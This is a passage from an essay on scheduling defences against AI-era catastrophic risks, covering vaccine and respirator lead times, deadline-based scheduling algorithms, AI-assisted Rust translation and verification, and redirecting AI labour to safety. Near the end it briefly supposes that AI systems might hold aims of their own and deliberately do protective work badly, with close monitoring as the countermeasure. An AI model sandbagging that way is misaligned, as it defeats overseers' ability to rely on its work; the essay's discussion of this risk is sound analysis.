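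Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020 and funded with more than $10 billion, shortened vaccine development mainly by overlapping its stages. A company normally waits for trial results before paying for large-scale production, because most candidates fail and the money spent on a factory would be wasted. The government took on that risk by funding factories and ordering doses in advance, so production began while the trials were still running. If running a trial and building a factory each take nine months, doing both at once saves nine months.

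Money did much less to shorten the trial itself. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart. The regulator then wanted at least two months of follow-up for at least half of them, and the company had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the groups.

Once regulators had approved the vaccines, manufacturing became the slowest step. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses were ready on time, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Manufacturers worldwide had made roughly 11 billion doses by the end of 2021.

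In 2021 the G7 governments and CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, adopted the 100 Days Mission. It aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic pathogen. For COVID-19, it took 326 days for a Western country to authorise a fully trialled vaccine. The mission has no single completion date, but CEPI's $3.5 billion plan for working towards it runs from 2022 to 2026.

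The 2020 tr*schedule* of two doses four weeks apart and two months of follow-up takes about 90 days, not counting the time to make doses and recruit volunteers, so running those trials more efficiently would not be enough. The mission therefore relies on work done before the outbreak, such as testing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses and keeping trial networks and factories ready. Regulators would probably also have to allow the first use after less follow-up.

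Even starting mass production of a vaccine within 100 days could be too slow for an engineered pathogen. *The Four Pillars* considers one whose infections double every three days and that health authorities recognise when 0.1% of the world has caught it. If nothing slowed the spread, everyone else would be infected after ten more doublings, or 30 days, which is 70 days before mass production would begin. Snyder-Beattie accepts that getting out of a catastrophe will probably require sophisticated medicines, and wants to use masks and clean air to keep power stations and laboratories staffed until those medicines exist.

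Production capacity can limit a defence even when the drug it needs already exists. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems may fail to recognise. They could force everybody to take antibiotics daily. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US antibiotic production, including drugs made for farm animals, would cover about 10% of Americans.

### Starting the slow parts first

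Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at the evaluation organisation METR, has urged people with general skills to consider moving from AI safety to biosecurity work such as stockpiling protective equipment. Cotra still thinks AI is a much greater risk, but that biosecurity is more neglected and has more straightforward work to do.

In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra gave a more general reason. Leading AI companies plan to use advanced AI to help protect against the dangers it creates, so Cotra suggests that people preparing for that period work now on whatever AI will be worst at then. Cotra's main example is the infrastructure for stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time and may gain little from AI by the time AI is dangerous. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined an AI that invents the perfect protective device and asks people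 to make 10 billion of them, but can't help make them. AI improves fastest where feedback is quick, as in programming, where code either runs or fails. Managing thousands of people through a year of manufacturing provides much slower feedback.

Cotra also thinks there might be only about 12 months between AI taking over AI research and the arrival of systems that people can't control. If P is 12 months, a defence would have to begin on the first day of that period, leaving no time for a month of argument about whether the period had begun. Social agreement also takes time, and Cotra expects an unfamiliar idea, such as a treaty to slow AI development, to need years of discussion before governments would consider using it.

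MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same distinction to decide what can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand is useful only until then, because AI will go on to find far more. But treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate no matter how capable AI is, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions. They also recommend work that reduces P in advance, such as changing the procurement and privacy rules that keep officials from using the best models.

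*Which questions can't we punt?* adds that even when thinking work seems like it can wait, somebody should do a brief first analysis in case it can't. For far-UVC, this reasoning favours starting the long exposure trials now and leaving most refinements of the lamp until AI can do them cheaply.

Buying early can waste money, because a better design may make the purchase obsolete. The loss is small for a respirator that keeps for 10 or 20 years and works against almost anything airborne, but larger for lamps in every office. A government could reasonably buy the respirators now and install the lamps in only some buildings at first.

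### Could robots or better designs shrink the remainder?

Cotra does not think P is permanent. Robotics is improving quickly, for many of the same reasons as language models. Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s, and thinks such systems might control enough machinery to run factories within a year or two of that. They could then produce protective equipment far faster than people can.

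That may well be right about the 2030s, but it doesn't help with a deadline in 2027 or 2028. Somebody has to build the robots first, and AI may help people make pathogens well before it can run a mask factory. Robots also can't shorten a two-month follow-up.

Better design is the more promising route, and it has worked already. Replacing disposable masks with elastomeric ones cuts the number of masks that factories must make for six months of protection by a factor of about 180. A vaccine that worked after one dose would take four weeks off the trial, and a mask that sealed on almost any face could remove the need for fit testing. Glycol vapour uses existing chemical plants. In each case, design work reduces the physical work, so some of the AI labour available for a defence should go into finding designs that are quick to make and install. But a new design usually has to go through testing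 and approval again. Far-UVC, for example, can treat a whole room without major building work, but it needs safety studies that older ultraviolet systems don't.

The best evidence that P is shrinking would be a shorter time between a finished design and wide use. Planners could compare how long similar factories take to open with and without AI and robots, and check whether a manufacturer will accept an order for millions of elastomeric respirators at under $17 each. They could also watch whether regulators begin to accept laboratory or simulated results in place of some of the follow-up, and run drills to see how many workers receive a mask within 24 hours. A robot that folds laundry or a long list of AI-designed drugs would be weak evidence of any of this. Until those times fall, a planner should put today's manufacturing and approval times into the formula, however fast research moves.

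## Ranking defences by deadline or by size of benefit

Defences often need the same people or money, so a planner who has worked out each one's deadline and lead time still has to decide which to work on first. One rule is to start with the defence that would prevent the most harm, and another is to start with the one due soonest.

### One team, three defences

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the two rules can differ. One team can build three defences, one at a time. Benefits are in arbitrary units of harm prevented, and a defence that misses its deadline provides no benefit.

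| Defence | Benefit | Months of work | Due in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 50 | 8 | 15 |

If the team ranks by benefit, it builds A first and finishes in month 12. By then B's deadline has passed, and C can't be ready before month 20, which is also too late, so the team saves only the 100 from A. If it ranks by deadline, it finishes B in month 6, C in month 14 and A in month 26, and saves all 210. Building A last loses none of its benefit because A has 18 months of slack.

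Now suppose that attackers will have the capability that A guards against in month 20 instead of month 30. The three defences need 26 months of work, so at least one of them will be late. If the team keeps to deadline order, the late one is A, the most valuable. It could instead drop one of the others at the start:

| Defence dropped | When the other two are ready | Benefit saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | B in month 6, C in month 14 | 110 |
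| B | C in month 8, A in month 20 | 150 |
| C | B in month 6, A in month 18 | 160 |

The best plan is to drop C and build B, then A, in order of their deadlines. The team therefore orders the work by deadline and uses the size of each benefit to choose what to drop when there isn't time for everything.

This result depends on late defences being worthless, but some defences, such as software repairs, keep part of their value after the first attacks. If each defence lost only 5% of its benefit for every month it was late, building all three in deadline order would save 180 and building B, A and then C would save 182.5, so the choice between the two orders would hardly matter.

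### What scheduling theory proves

Operations researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s, usually as a set of jobs waiting for one machine. J. R. Jackson published the basic result, the earliest-due-date rule, in 1955. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) explains that doing the jobs in order of their deadlines makes the longest delay as short as possible, so this order meets every deadline if any order can.

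The proof starts with a schedule in which two neighbouring jobs are out of deadline order and swaps them. The job with the earlier deadline now finishes sooner. The other job finishes when its neighbour used to, but it has a later deadline, so it is no more overdue than its neighbour was. A swap therefore never increases the worst delay, and enough swaps put any schedule in deadline order.

If working in deadline order won't finish every defence on time, no other order will, and the planner has to drop a defence, hire more people, shorten the work or delay the threat. The planner can set the order without knowing the lead times, which are hard to estimate, but needs them to check whether every defence will be finished on time.

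The rule also covers work that other work depends on. Suppose C can't begin until somebody has built a database. C takes 8 months and is due in month 15, so the database is due in month 7, although no threat is aimed at the database. A planner who listed only threats and their matching defences would miss that deadline.

New threats will also appear while the team is working. If the team can switch jobs partway through without losing time, it should always work on the available job with the earliest deadline. Lenstra and Shmoys prove that this rule still minimises the worst delay, and it requires no forecast of new threats. Real teams do lose time when they switch, and if they can't switch at all, finding the best schedule is much harder.

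Jackson's rule doesn't tell a planner what to drop. In the version where A is due in month 20, it keeps the worst delay down to six months, but the job that is six months late is the one worth 100. J. M. Moore's *An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm* (1968) gives a method for a different goal, making as few jobs late as possible. According to *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs* (2026), a short supplement to Moore's paper gave a second, faster method, which Moore credited to T. Hodgson. This second method is now called the Moore–Hodgson algorithm.

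The lecture notes *Basic Scheduling Algorithms for Single Machine Problems* describe a method that gets as many jobs as possible done on time. The planner adds jobs one by one in deadline order. Whenever the newest job would finish late, the planner drops the longest job accepted so far, which may be the new one. This frees as much time as possible for the jobs still to come.

The planner accepts B and C, finds that A would finish in month 26, and rejects A because it is the longest. Two of the three defences are then on time, which is the most possible, but they save 110 while the best pair saves 160, because the algorithm maximises the number of jobs finished on time regardless of their value. Lenstra and Shmoys' book illustrates the difference with a story about two of its authors, who were circling a foggy airport among more planes than could land before their fuel ran out. Minimising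 the number of crashes was easy, but minimising the number of deaths was hard. The two hoped the controllers would minimise crashes, because their plane was very small and would have had low priority if the aim were to minimise deaths.

A planner of defences usually faces the hard problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs* (2026) describes the standard method, which Eugene Lawler and Moore published in 1969. The method relies on the fact that at least one best plan runs its on-time jobs in deadline order, so the planner only has to choose which jobs to finish on time.

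The method goes through the jobs in deadline order and records the most benefit that each possible amount of work could deliver on time. After B, the record has one entry, 60 for 6 months of work. Adding C creates entries of 50 for 8 months and 110 for 14. Adding A creates entries of 100 for 12 months, 160 for 18 and 150 for 20. All three would take 26 months, which is past A's deadline, so the planner removes that entry, leaving 160 as the best.

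A list of 20 defences with deadlines up to five years (60 months) away would need about 20 × 60 = 1,200 small calculations, which a computer does instantly. Estimating the inputs is harder for a planner. These results assume that deadlines and lead times are known exactly, and the benefits may be even harder to estimate, since few people could say whether a respirator stockpile prevents twice as much harm as a repaired power grid or half as much.

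### Speed-ups that reverse the order

A team running late can also try to work faster. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even a small speed-up can matter a great deal if it reverses the order in which a threat and its defence arrive. Extra funding might bring a commercially popular AI tool forward by only weeks or months, but it might bring one with little commercial appeal forward by years.

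Defence C, due in month 15 and worth 50, shows where a three-month speed-up pays:

| C ready without the speed-up | C ready with it | Benefit gained |
|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | Month 7 | 0 |
| Month 17 | Month 14 | 50 |
| Month 24 | Month 21 | 0 |

The same three-month speed-up adds a benefit of 50 in one case and none in the other two. It helps only if the defence would otherwise have been late by three months or less.

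The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a similar argument in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals. IFP thinks that targeted changes to the conditions for AI progress in a field, such as the supply of training data, could determine whether a capability's offensive or defensive use comes first.

The logic is sound but hard to apply, because a funder can't tell that C is in the middle row without knowing both dates to within a couple of months, and nobody has estimates that good. If the deadline were equally likely to fall in any month of a two-year period that covered both finishing dates, a three-month speed-up would have a 3 in 24 chance of getting C finished before a deadline it would otherwise miss. Its expected benefit would be 50 × 3/24, or about 6, which may still be worth funding if the speed-up costs little. The benefit is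 also less all-or-nothing for a defence that keeps some value when late. If C lost 5% of its full value a month, moving it from month 24 to month 21 would gain 7.5.

### Work that later AI may do anyway

The discussion so far has assumed that a month of work is worth the same whenever the team does it. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the timing of work to prevent human extinction and comparable catastrophes can change its value tenfold or more.

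One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may learn that the danger came from something else, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

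Other considerations favour starting early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and so does anything that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable. Recruiting can multiply later effort, and Ord suggested that an hour of it might yield a hundred hours of work. Some projects also have what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before. Ord was least sure how much serial depth mattered for research, but it is probably the most important of these considerations for defences that need long trials and factory construction.

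Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on choosing a direction and building up resources, and leave most of the research on specific risks until later. Some early research would still be needed to find out whether a risk was credible and to interest other academics. This advice assumed a long wait, and Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. With 25 years to prepare, it makes sense to recruit people who need years of training, but they would not be ready for a deadline 18 months away.

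*Which questions can't we punt?*, by Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, applies nearsightedness to research on AI strategy and adds a newer reason to wait. Researchers are too few to answer all the open questions, and at some point AI will supply far more research than people can. The essay's rough guess is that research capacity will increase a hundredfold in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. An answer that nobody needs until after that date is worth little now, because AI will be able to produce a better one with little effort. The essay therefore recommends working on questions that people have to settle before then, even when the questions that can wait matter more.

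Researchers who rank defences by deadline would postpone designing laws for living alongside superintelligent AI and deciding how to divide up distant galaxies. They would keep working on which of society's checks and balances will fail as AI takes over more tasks, because people have to repair those in advance. They would assume that questions about later stages can wait unless there is a particular reason to work on them now.

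This is a form of ranking by deadline, in which an answer is due by the date of the decision that depends on it. It suits research much better than stockpiling, where most of the lead time is physical work.

In a comment on the essay, Ord accepted the reasoning but thought it should be a factor in choosing what to work on and not a filter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do no appreciable amount. In the first case, work done today keeps less than 1% of its value. In the second, it keeps all of it. The expected value is then

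0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

of what it would have been without the prospect of AI help, or about half. If the chance of AI help is 90%, the figure is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, a cut of roughly ten times. Halving the value of a project often isn't enough to change the decision, because the best project of one kind can easily be more than twice as good as the best of another.

Ord also applied this to a whole field. If the value of extra work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done there, a topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken by AI should get half as much work as an equally important topic with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. A $15 million budget would be split into $10 million for a topic with no chance of being overtaken and $5 million for one with a 50% chance. That $5 million is much more than the minimal first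 analysis that the essay recommends for questions that can wait.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic but disputed how to use it. Work on a question that AI might answer is useful only if the AI help doesn't come. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought researchers should plan explicitly for that situation and ask how much they could achieve in it, instead of just assigning the work a lower value. If their work would be twice as effective there, perhaps because nobody else would be doing it, a 50% chance of AI help would not reduce its value. If it would be half as effective, it would keep only a quarter of its value. Researchers might also do more good by making timely AI help more likely.

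Ord agreed that this was technically correct and said it is easy to do within a project, where a researcher can imagine having no advanced AI advice. It is harder when choosing between projects.

They also disagreed about how often anyone could be 90% sure of AI help. Cotton-Barratt thought this was not so difficult, given how much progress very capable AI would bring. On this view, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. Ord thought few topics would reach 90%, because outside researchers might not have access to the best AI, and AI might improve at engineering well before philosophy. People might also need the answers sooner than expected, because new ideas take time to spread.

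Ord's reasons seem strong enough to rule out treating AI help as nearly certain, at least for defences that depend on persuading officials or the public. A discount is therefore better than a filter. In the version of the example where A is due in month 20, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do A's work in time without the team. The team's work on A is then worth about 50 instead of 100, so dropping A is as good as dropping C. If the chance is higher, the team should drop A, even though A is still the most valuable defence.

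Ord has since applied the same caution to the dates, arguing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world calls for a portfolio of work. In an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord accepted that work aimed at early dates has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

### Benefits that have no deadline

If defences are scheduled by when threats will arrive, it is unclear where to place a medicine that would save lives whenever it arrived. IFP raises this objection to differential technological development in general, arguing that the strategy looks only at the risks of new technologies and neglects the very large benefits of getting them sooner. Its example is a list by the global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen, which includes malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Together, the listed technologies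 would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Trefethen considers each of them achievable, but they probably won't be available within five years.

The objection is serious for anyone who applies the deadline rule literally. A job with no deadline always goes last, and the team never gets to it as long as new threats keep appearing. But delaying a medicine still does harm. If the whole list would save 3.6 million lives a year, each month's delay to it means about 300,000 more deaths.

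A planner can account for that loss when setting the schedule. In the version where A is due in month 30, the team might also make a medicine that takes four months of work and prevents 2 units of harm in every month after it is ready. In strict deadline order, the team finishes the medicine last, in month 30. If it makes the medicine just before A instead, the medicine is ready in month 18 and A in month 30, exactly on time. This order prevents 24 more units of harm and loses no other benefit, although it leaves no room for delay on A.

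Now suppose the medicine prevents 10 units a month. The team should make it first, finishing in month 4, even though B will then miss its deadline. Having the medicine 14 months sooner is worth 140 units, and B is worth only 60. The two plans are equally good if the medicine prevents 60/14, or about 4.3, units a month. Below that figure, the team should meet every deadline and work on the medicine in whatever time the deadlines leave free.

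When jobs have no deadlines, the planner divides the harm from a month's delay to each job by the months of work it needs, and starts with the highest result. W. E. Smith proved this rule in 1956, and Lenstra and Shmoys present it alongside Jackson's. A vaccine that prevents 10 units of harm a month and takes 2 months of work scores 5, so it goes ahead of one that prevents 12 units a month and takes 6 months, which scores 2. The total harm from waiting is 116 units in that order and 152 in the other.

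However, Smith's rule can give a worse schedule when defences have deadlines. If the team applies it to the benefits of the original three defences, B comes first, A second and C last, so C is late and the team saves 160 instead of 210. A planner with both kinds of work has to compare whole schedules, as in the medicine example.

The conflict is usually milder than in these examples, which assume there is only one team. Malaria vaccine trials and hospital software repairs rarely need the same people, so a government can often do both at once. The two projects compete mainly for money, and the next million dollars can be better spent on a large benefit with no deadline than on a small defence due next month.

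## Building now with weaker AI or waiting for stronger AI

A team that has chosen a defence must also decide when to start building it. If AI is improving quickly, a team that begins next year may finish before one that begins today, because it will have much better tools. Writers on space travel and computing worked out the arithmetic of this choice well before it mattered for AI.

### The wait calculation

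A faster ship launched decades later may overtake a crew that sets off for another star today. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called the choice of departure date the wait calculation. The best date balances the faster travel gained by waiting against the years spent waiting. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result for a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. If growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the journey will take 145 years.

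*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) applied the same reasoning to computers. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months, so someone with a very long calculation could finish it sooner by waiting a year and then buying a faster machine. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound and also applies to AI.

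Suppose a defence needs W months of work with today's AI, and AI makes that work twice as fast every d months. A team that waits t months, and then uses the same tools until the end, finishes in month

t + W·2^(−t/d)

As an illustration, with invented numbers, let W be 24 and d be 4:

| Start in month | Speed compared with today | Months of work | Finish in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
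| 4 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.5 | 17.5 |

The best wait is about 8 months, and the team then finishes in about month 14, ten months sooner than if it had started at once. Gottbrath and colleagues showed that waiting helps only if the job would otherwise take longer than d/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time d. That cut-off is 5.8 months here, so a team with less work should start immediately.

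All this assumes that the team can't change its tools partway through. If it can move to better AI as soon as it comes out and keep the work it has already done, starting at once gives the earliest finish. Its speed after t months is 2^(t/4), and adding up the work done by month T gives

5.8 × (2^(T/4) − 1) = 24

so T is about 9.5 months. That beats the best possible wait by four and a half months. Waiting therefore brings the finish forward only when early work ties the team to old tools or will have to be thrown away. A hospital system that signs a five-year contract for a fixed product is in that position, but a team of programmers who can switch models in an afternoon is not.

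Waiting can still save money. If the team with changeable tools starts in month 8, it finishes in about month 12, after four months of work instead of nine and a half. A funder with a distant deadline might reasonably accept the later finish and spend the savings on another defence.

Waiting also assumes that AI will keep improving. Kennedy argued that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change, and Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's warning against delaying in the hope of a breakthrough that beats the known rate. In the example, if AI stopped improving just after the team decided to wait eight months, the team would finish in month 32, when it could have finished in month 24 by starting at once. If progress only slowed, so that AI speed doubled every eight months instead of every four, the team would finish in month 20, still sooner than if it had started at once with tools it couldn't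 change.

### Rewriting unsafe code

Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, where a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. Attackers use such mistakes to crash systems or run their own code. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) attributes about 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code to these mistakes. Rust, a newer language, enforces strict rules about memory before a program runs, which prevents most of these flaws without anyone having to find them individually.

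IFP proposed using AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. A temporary nonprofit with tens of staff and about $100 million would choose the most important neglected libraries (packages of code that other programs rely on), check that each translation behaved like the original, and help maintainers and users switch. IFP estimated that this would save about $2 billion.

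IFP's proposal already included some wait-calculation reasoning. IFP advised against spending heavily on elaborate software to guide AI through particular translation tasks, because it expected general models to solve many of those problems by default. Such software helps weaker models but loses much of its value when better ones arrive.

The better models arrived within a year. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.) The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that 64 copies of Claude rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, and that every change had to pass two adversarial reviews. None of the resulting code compiled,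 so Claude spent roughly 12 more hours fixing about 1,600 errors. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), the whole job took 11 days. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's remark that barely anyone noticed.

The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line, not counting Sumner's time. IFP had budgeted $1 a line to cover all costs. At Bun's rate, AI charges for 100 million lines would be about $31 million, roughly what IFP had budgeted for everything except expert staff.

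Toub (2026) gives another example besides Bun in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The port produced 800,000 lines of Rust in three months, and Toub says a rewrite of that size wasn't affordable before AI agents. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted Rust replacement for giflib, a C library that handles GIF images. Google checked it with differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same large set of generated inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation still needed human oversight.

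These were favourable cases. Sumner knew Bun thoroughly, and his employer supplied the AI. Botmonster Tech thinks one person with AI agents can now port a big project, but only if the tests are good. IFP wanted libraries that had few maintainers and enough tests to validate a translation. Those requirements probably conflict, since a library with few maintainers is more likely to have poorly maintained tests.

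Rust also leaves other kinds of flaws in place. Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has replaced some of its basic commands with Rust versions, which have since received 44 security advisories, none of which concerned memory. In August, Openwall (2026) published an AI-assisted audit of Rust code that confirmed 63 faults by triggering them. A complete Great Refactor would remove the largest class of flaws from the code it covered, but attackers could still look for other kinds.

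The Great Refactor doesn't appear to have started as an organisation, and IFP still lists it among projects that "need people to build them". Parts of the work are under way elsewhere. The TRACTOR programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds research on translating C into Rust, including a project described in the University of Illinois' *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that combines machine learning with formal checks. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group has a memory-safe version of sudo, the command that gives a user administrator's powers. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) reports that this version is now in use at scale and announces a $100,000 grant, a thousandth of the Great Refactor's proposed budget.

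Teams have little reason to wait for better models before starting the rest. A hundred million lines is about 187 times the size of Bun. At 11 days per Bun-sized portion, 20 teams working in parallel would need a little under three and a half months to translate it. By the rule above, waiting would bring the finish forward only if AI speed were doubling more often than about every ten weeks, and only if the teams couldn't change models as they went. Unfamiliar code with poor tests would take longer, perhaps much longer, but testing that on ten libraries would cost a team very little. This defence is also already late, because attackers have been able to download a model that builds exploits since September 2026.

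### Proving software correct

Formal verification goes further than translation. Engineers write an exact description of what a program must do, called a specification, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas tests can try only some of them.

In 2025 IFP thought that verifying the software in all critical infrastructure would be "horrifically expensive" and advised against trying yet. It expected that better models might quite suddenly make verification affordable. Until then, it wanted governments to measure how well AI handles long software tasks, so they would know when to act, and to set up the policies and relationships they would need to act quickly.

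AI has since become far better at proof. The strongest models can prove hard new theorems and write the proofs in a form that a computer can check. Applying that skill to old software takes more preparation. In 2026, Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in this work, began with a piece of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that had contained a known security flaw. One step in the code counts how much memory it will need, and a later step writes the data. The flaw arose between these steps, so the engineers had to keep both exactly as they were. If they had simplified that part away, they would have proved "the absence of a bug that cannot occur". They rewrote the code in Rust, recorded every departure from the original C, ran both versions on the same inputs and then verified the result.

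That is one small piece of one program, a long way from all critical infrastructure. But the old program can sometimes serve as the specification, which makes the job much easier to automate. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a system in which a language model translates C into Rust and a second tool, still in development, formally checks that the two programs behave alike. It is designed for programs that do several things at once, which are especially hard to test.

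If a new program is proved to behave like the original, it will also repeat any mistakes in the original's logic. Ruling those out requires someone to specify what the program must never do. For a power station's controller, AI can draft that specification, but the engineers who run the plant have to confirm it, and better models won't speed that up much. So IFP's advice to hold back looks right for 2025 but is probably out of date now for small, critical components, where agreeing on the specification is the slow part.

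### What to do while waiting

Even when waiting is the right choice for the main work, some preparation should start immediately. Suppose the team in the first example also needs six months of preparation that AI can't speed up. If it waits eight months, prepares for six and then does the main work with the AI that was available in month 8, it finishes in month 20. If it prepares during the wait, it still finishes in month 14.

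For software, much of this preparation consists of tests. AI can write many of them, so the first to collect are those that depend on what particular people know. Old programs contain years of bug fixes and compatibility decisions, as *automating c to rust translation* (2026) points out, and the reasons for them may be known only to a maintainer who is about to retire. A test that records such a decision will be useful to any later model.

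Data can take just as long to obtain. Government agencies and universities hold scientific datasets that AI developers can't use, often because of old regulations or because nobody could make money from releasing them. IFP wants governments to release the valuable ones. A dataset on pathogens or industrial faults could help train several generations of models. It may also help attackers, so somebody has to check its contents before it is released.

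Slow government purchasing is a more predictable obstacle. IFP expects it to delay automated rewriting of the code in critical infrastructure. It notes that officials could fix this before the technology is ready, for example by approving suppliers in advance or changing purchasing rules to favour memory-safe software.

Trained people are scarce too. *The Great Refactor* cites one company's estimate that there are a thousand times as many C++ programmers as Rust programmers. A maintainer who can't read Rust is unlikely to adopt even a good Rust version of a library. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is paying for a three-year PhD project at the University of Bristol to make automated translation more rigorous. A translator tuned to the models of 2026 would be obsolete long before the project ended, but the student's training and a better way of judging whether a translation is faithful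 should both remain useful.

Simple tools keep more of their value. The software in Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* uses a language model for the core translation and avoids complicated arrangements of agents around it. That probably makes it easier to swap in a better model later, so the project would not be stuck with the tools it started with.

### Redirecting AI labour once AI does the research

The leading AI companies are relying on an extreme form of waiting. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve increasingly using AI to make later AI safe. Cotra favours a broader version. Once AI has largely taken over AI research, companies would move as much AI labour as possible from building more capable systems to protecting people from them. The AI would work on controlling later AI systems, repairing software, defending against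 pathogens and helping governments reach agreements.

Cotra sees redirecting AI labour away from improving AI as a way to make a pause less all-or-nothing. Companies could choose any point between putting nearly all AI labour into better AI, which makes progress as fast as possible, and putting in none, which stops it. They would also have something useful to do with the time they gained. If there were clear evidence that vastly superhuman AI was a year away, Cotra would want to stretch that year to ten or more.

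Cotra's main worry is that the companies won't make the switch. At the time of the interview, none had said what share of its AI labour would go to safety. Cotra imagined a company whose AI could do the work of 100,000 very capable people, with perhaps 100 of those assigned to safety. Suppose the protective work would take one person 5,000 years and could be split evenly among any number of workers. It would take 100 workers 50 years, 5,000 workers (5% of the total) one year, and half the total about five weeks. In this example, the share assigned to safety matters far more than a further improvement of a few percent in the AI.

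Competition pushes that share down, because a company that diverts its AI from ordinary AI research risks losing its lead. Wiblin suggested a contract in which every company would spend half its computing power on safety. Cotra thought this would probably run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to tell safety research from ordinary AI research. Cotra would prefer companies to disclose the share and raise it steadily on a schedule, so that they don't have to make one enormous change under pressure.

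Cotra thinks the plan also requires a period of at least six months to a year in which AI is very useful but people can still control it. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

AI might also be excellent at AI research and poor at everything else during that period. Cotra suggests using its research skill to train it in the missing subjects, such as biodefence. More troublingly, the AI might have aims of its own and deliberately do the protective work badly. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people could still get useful work out of early systems by monitoring them closely, but if they couldn't, they would have to build the defences without AI's help.

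Governments, charities and universities might also lack access to the best models. A company with a large lead might keep its best model to itself, or computing power might become too expensive for outsiders. Cotra expected the best models to remain on sale at the start of the period, because no leading company was far ahead of the others, but was much less sure about what would follow. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders shows that a developer can already choose who gets help first. An organisation that wants early access would benefit from building a relationship with developers beforehand.

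Cotra suggested that funders could protect themselves against high prices by buying shares in chip companies, or by owning chips and renting them out until the funders needed them. Funders would still need permission to run a good model on those chips, and they would have to make decisions faster. Coefficient Giving, where Cotra then worked, spent more than 80% of its grant money on salaries, and a proposal could pass through up to four layers of approval. It would struggle to spend a billion dollars on AI labour within a few months under that system.

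Outsiders who couldn't get the best models could fall back on open-weight ones. In late 2026, open-weight models were about six months behind the best models at hacking. If the whole period lasted 12 months, a similar lag would use up half of it.

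## Planning when the arrival date is uncertain

Nobody knows when a dangerous capability will arrive, so a planner has to work with a range of dates, some more likely than others. The two dates that matter most here are the median, by which the capability is as likely as not to have arrived, and the 10th percentile, an earlier date by which there is only a 10% chance that it has.

A defence that is ready on the median date for a dangerous capability's arrival has a 50% chance of being late. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to be late than early.

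### The percentile rule

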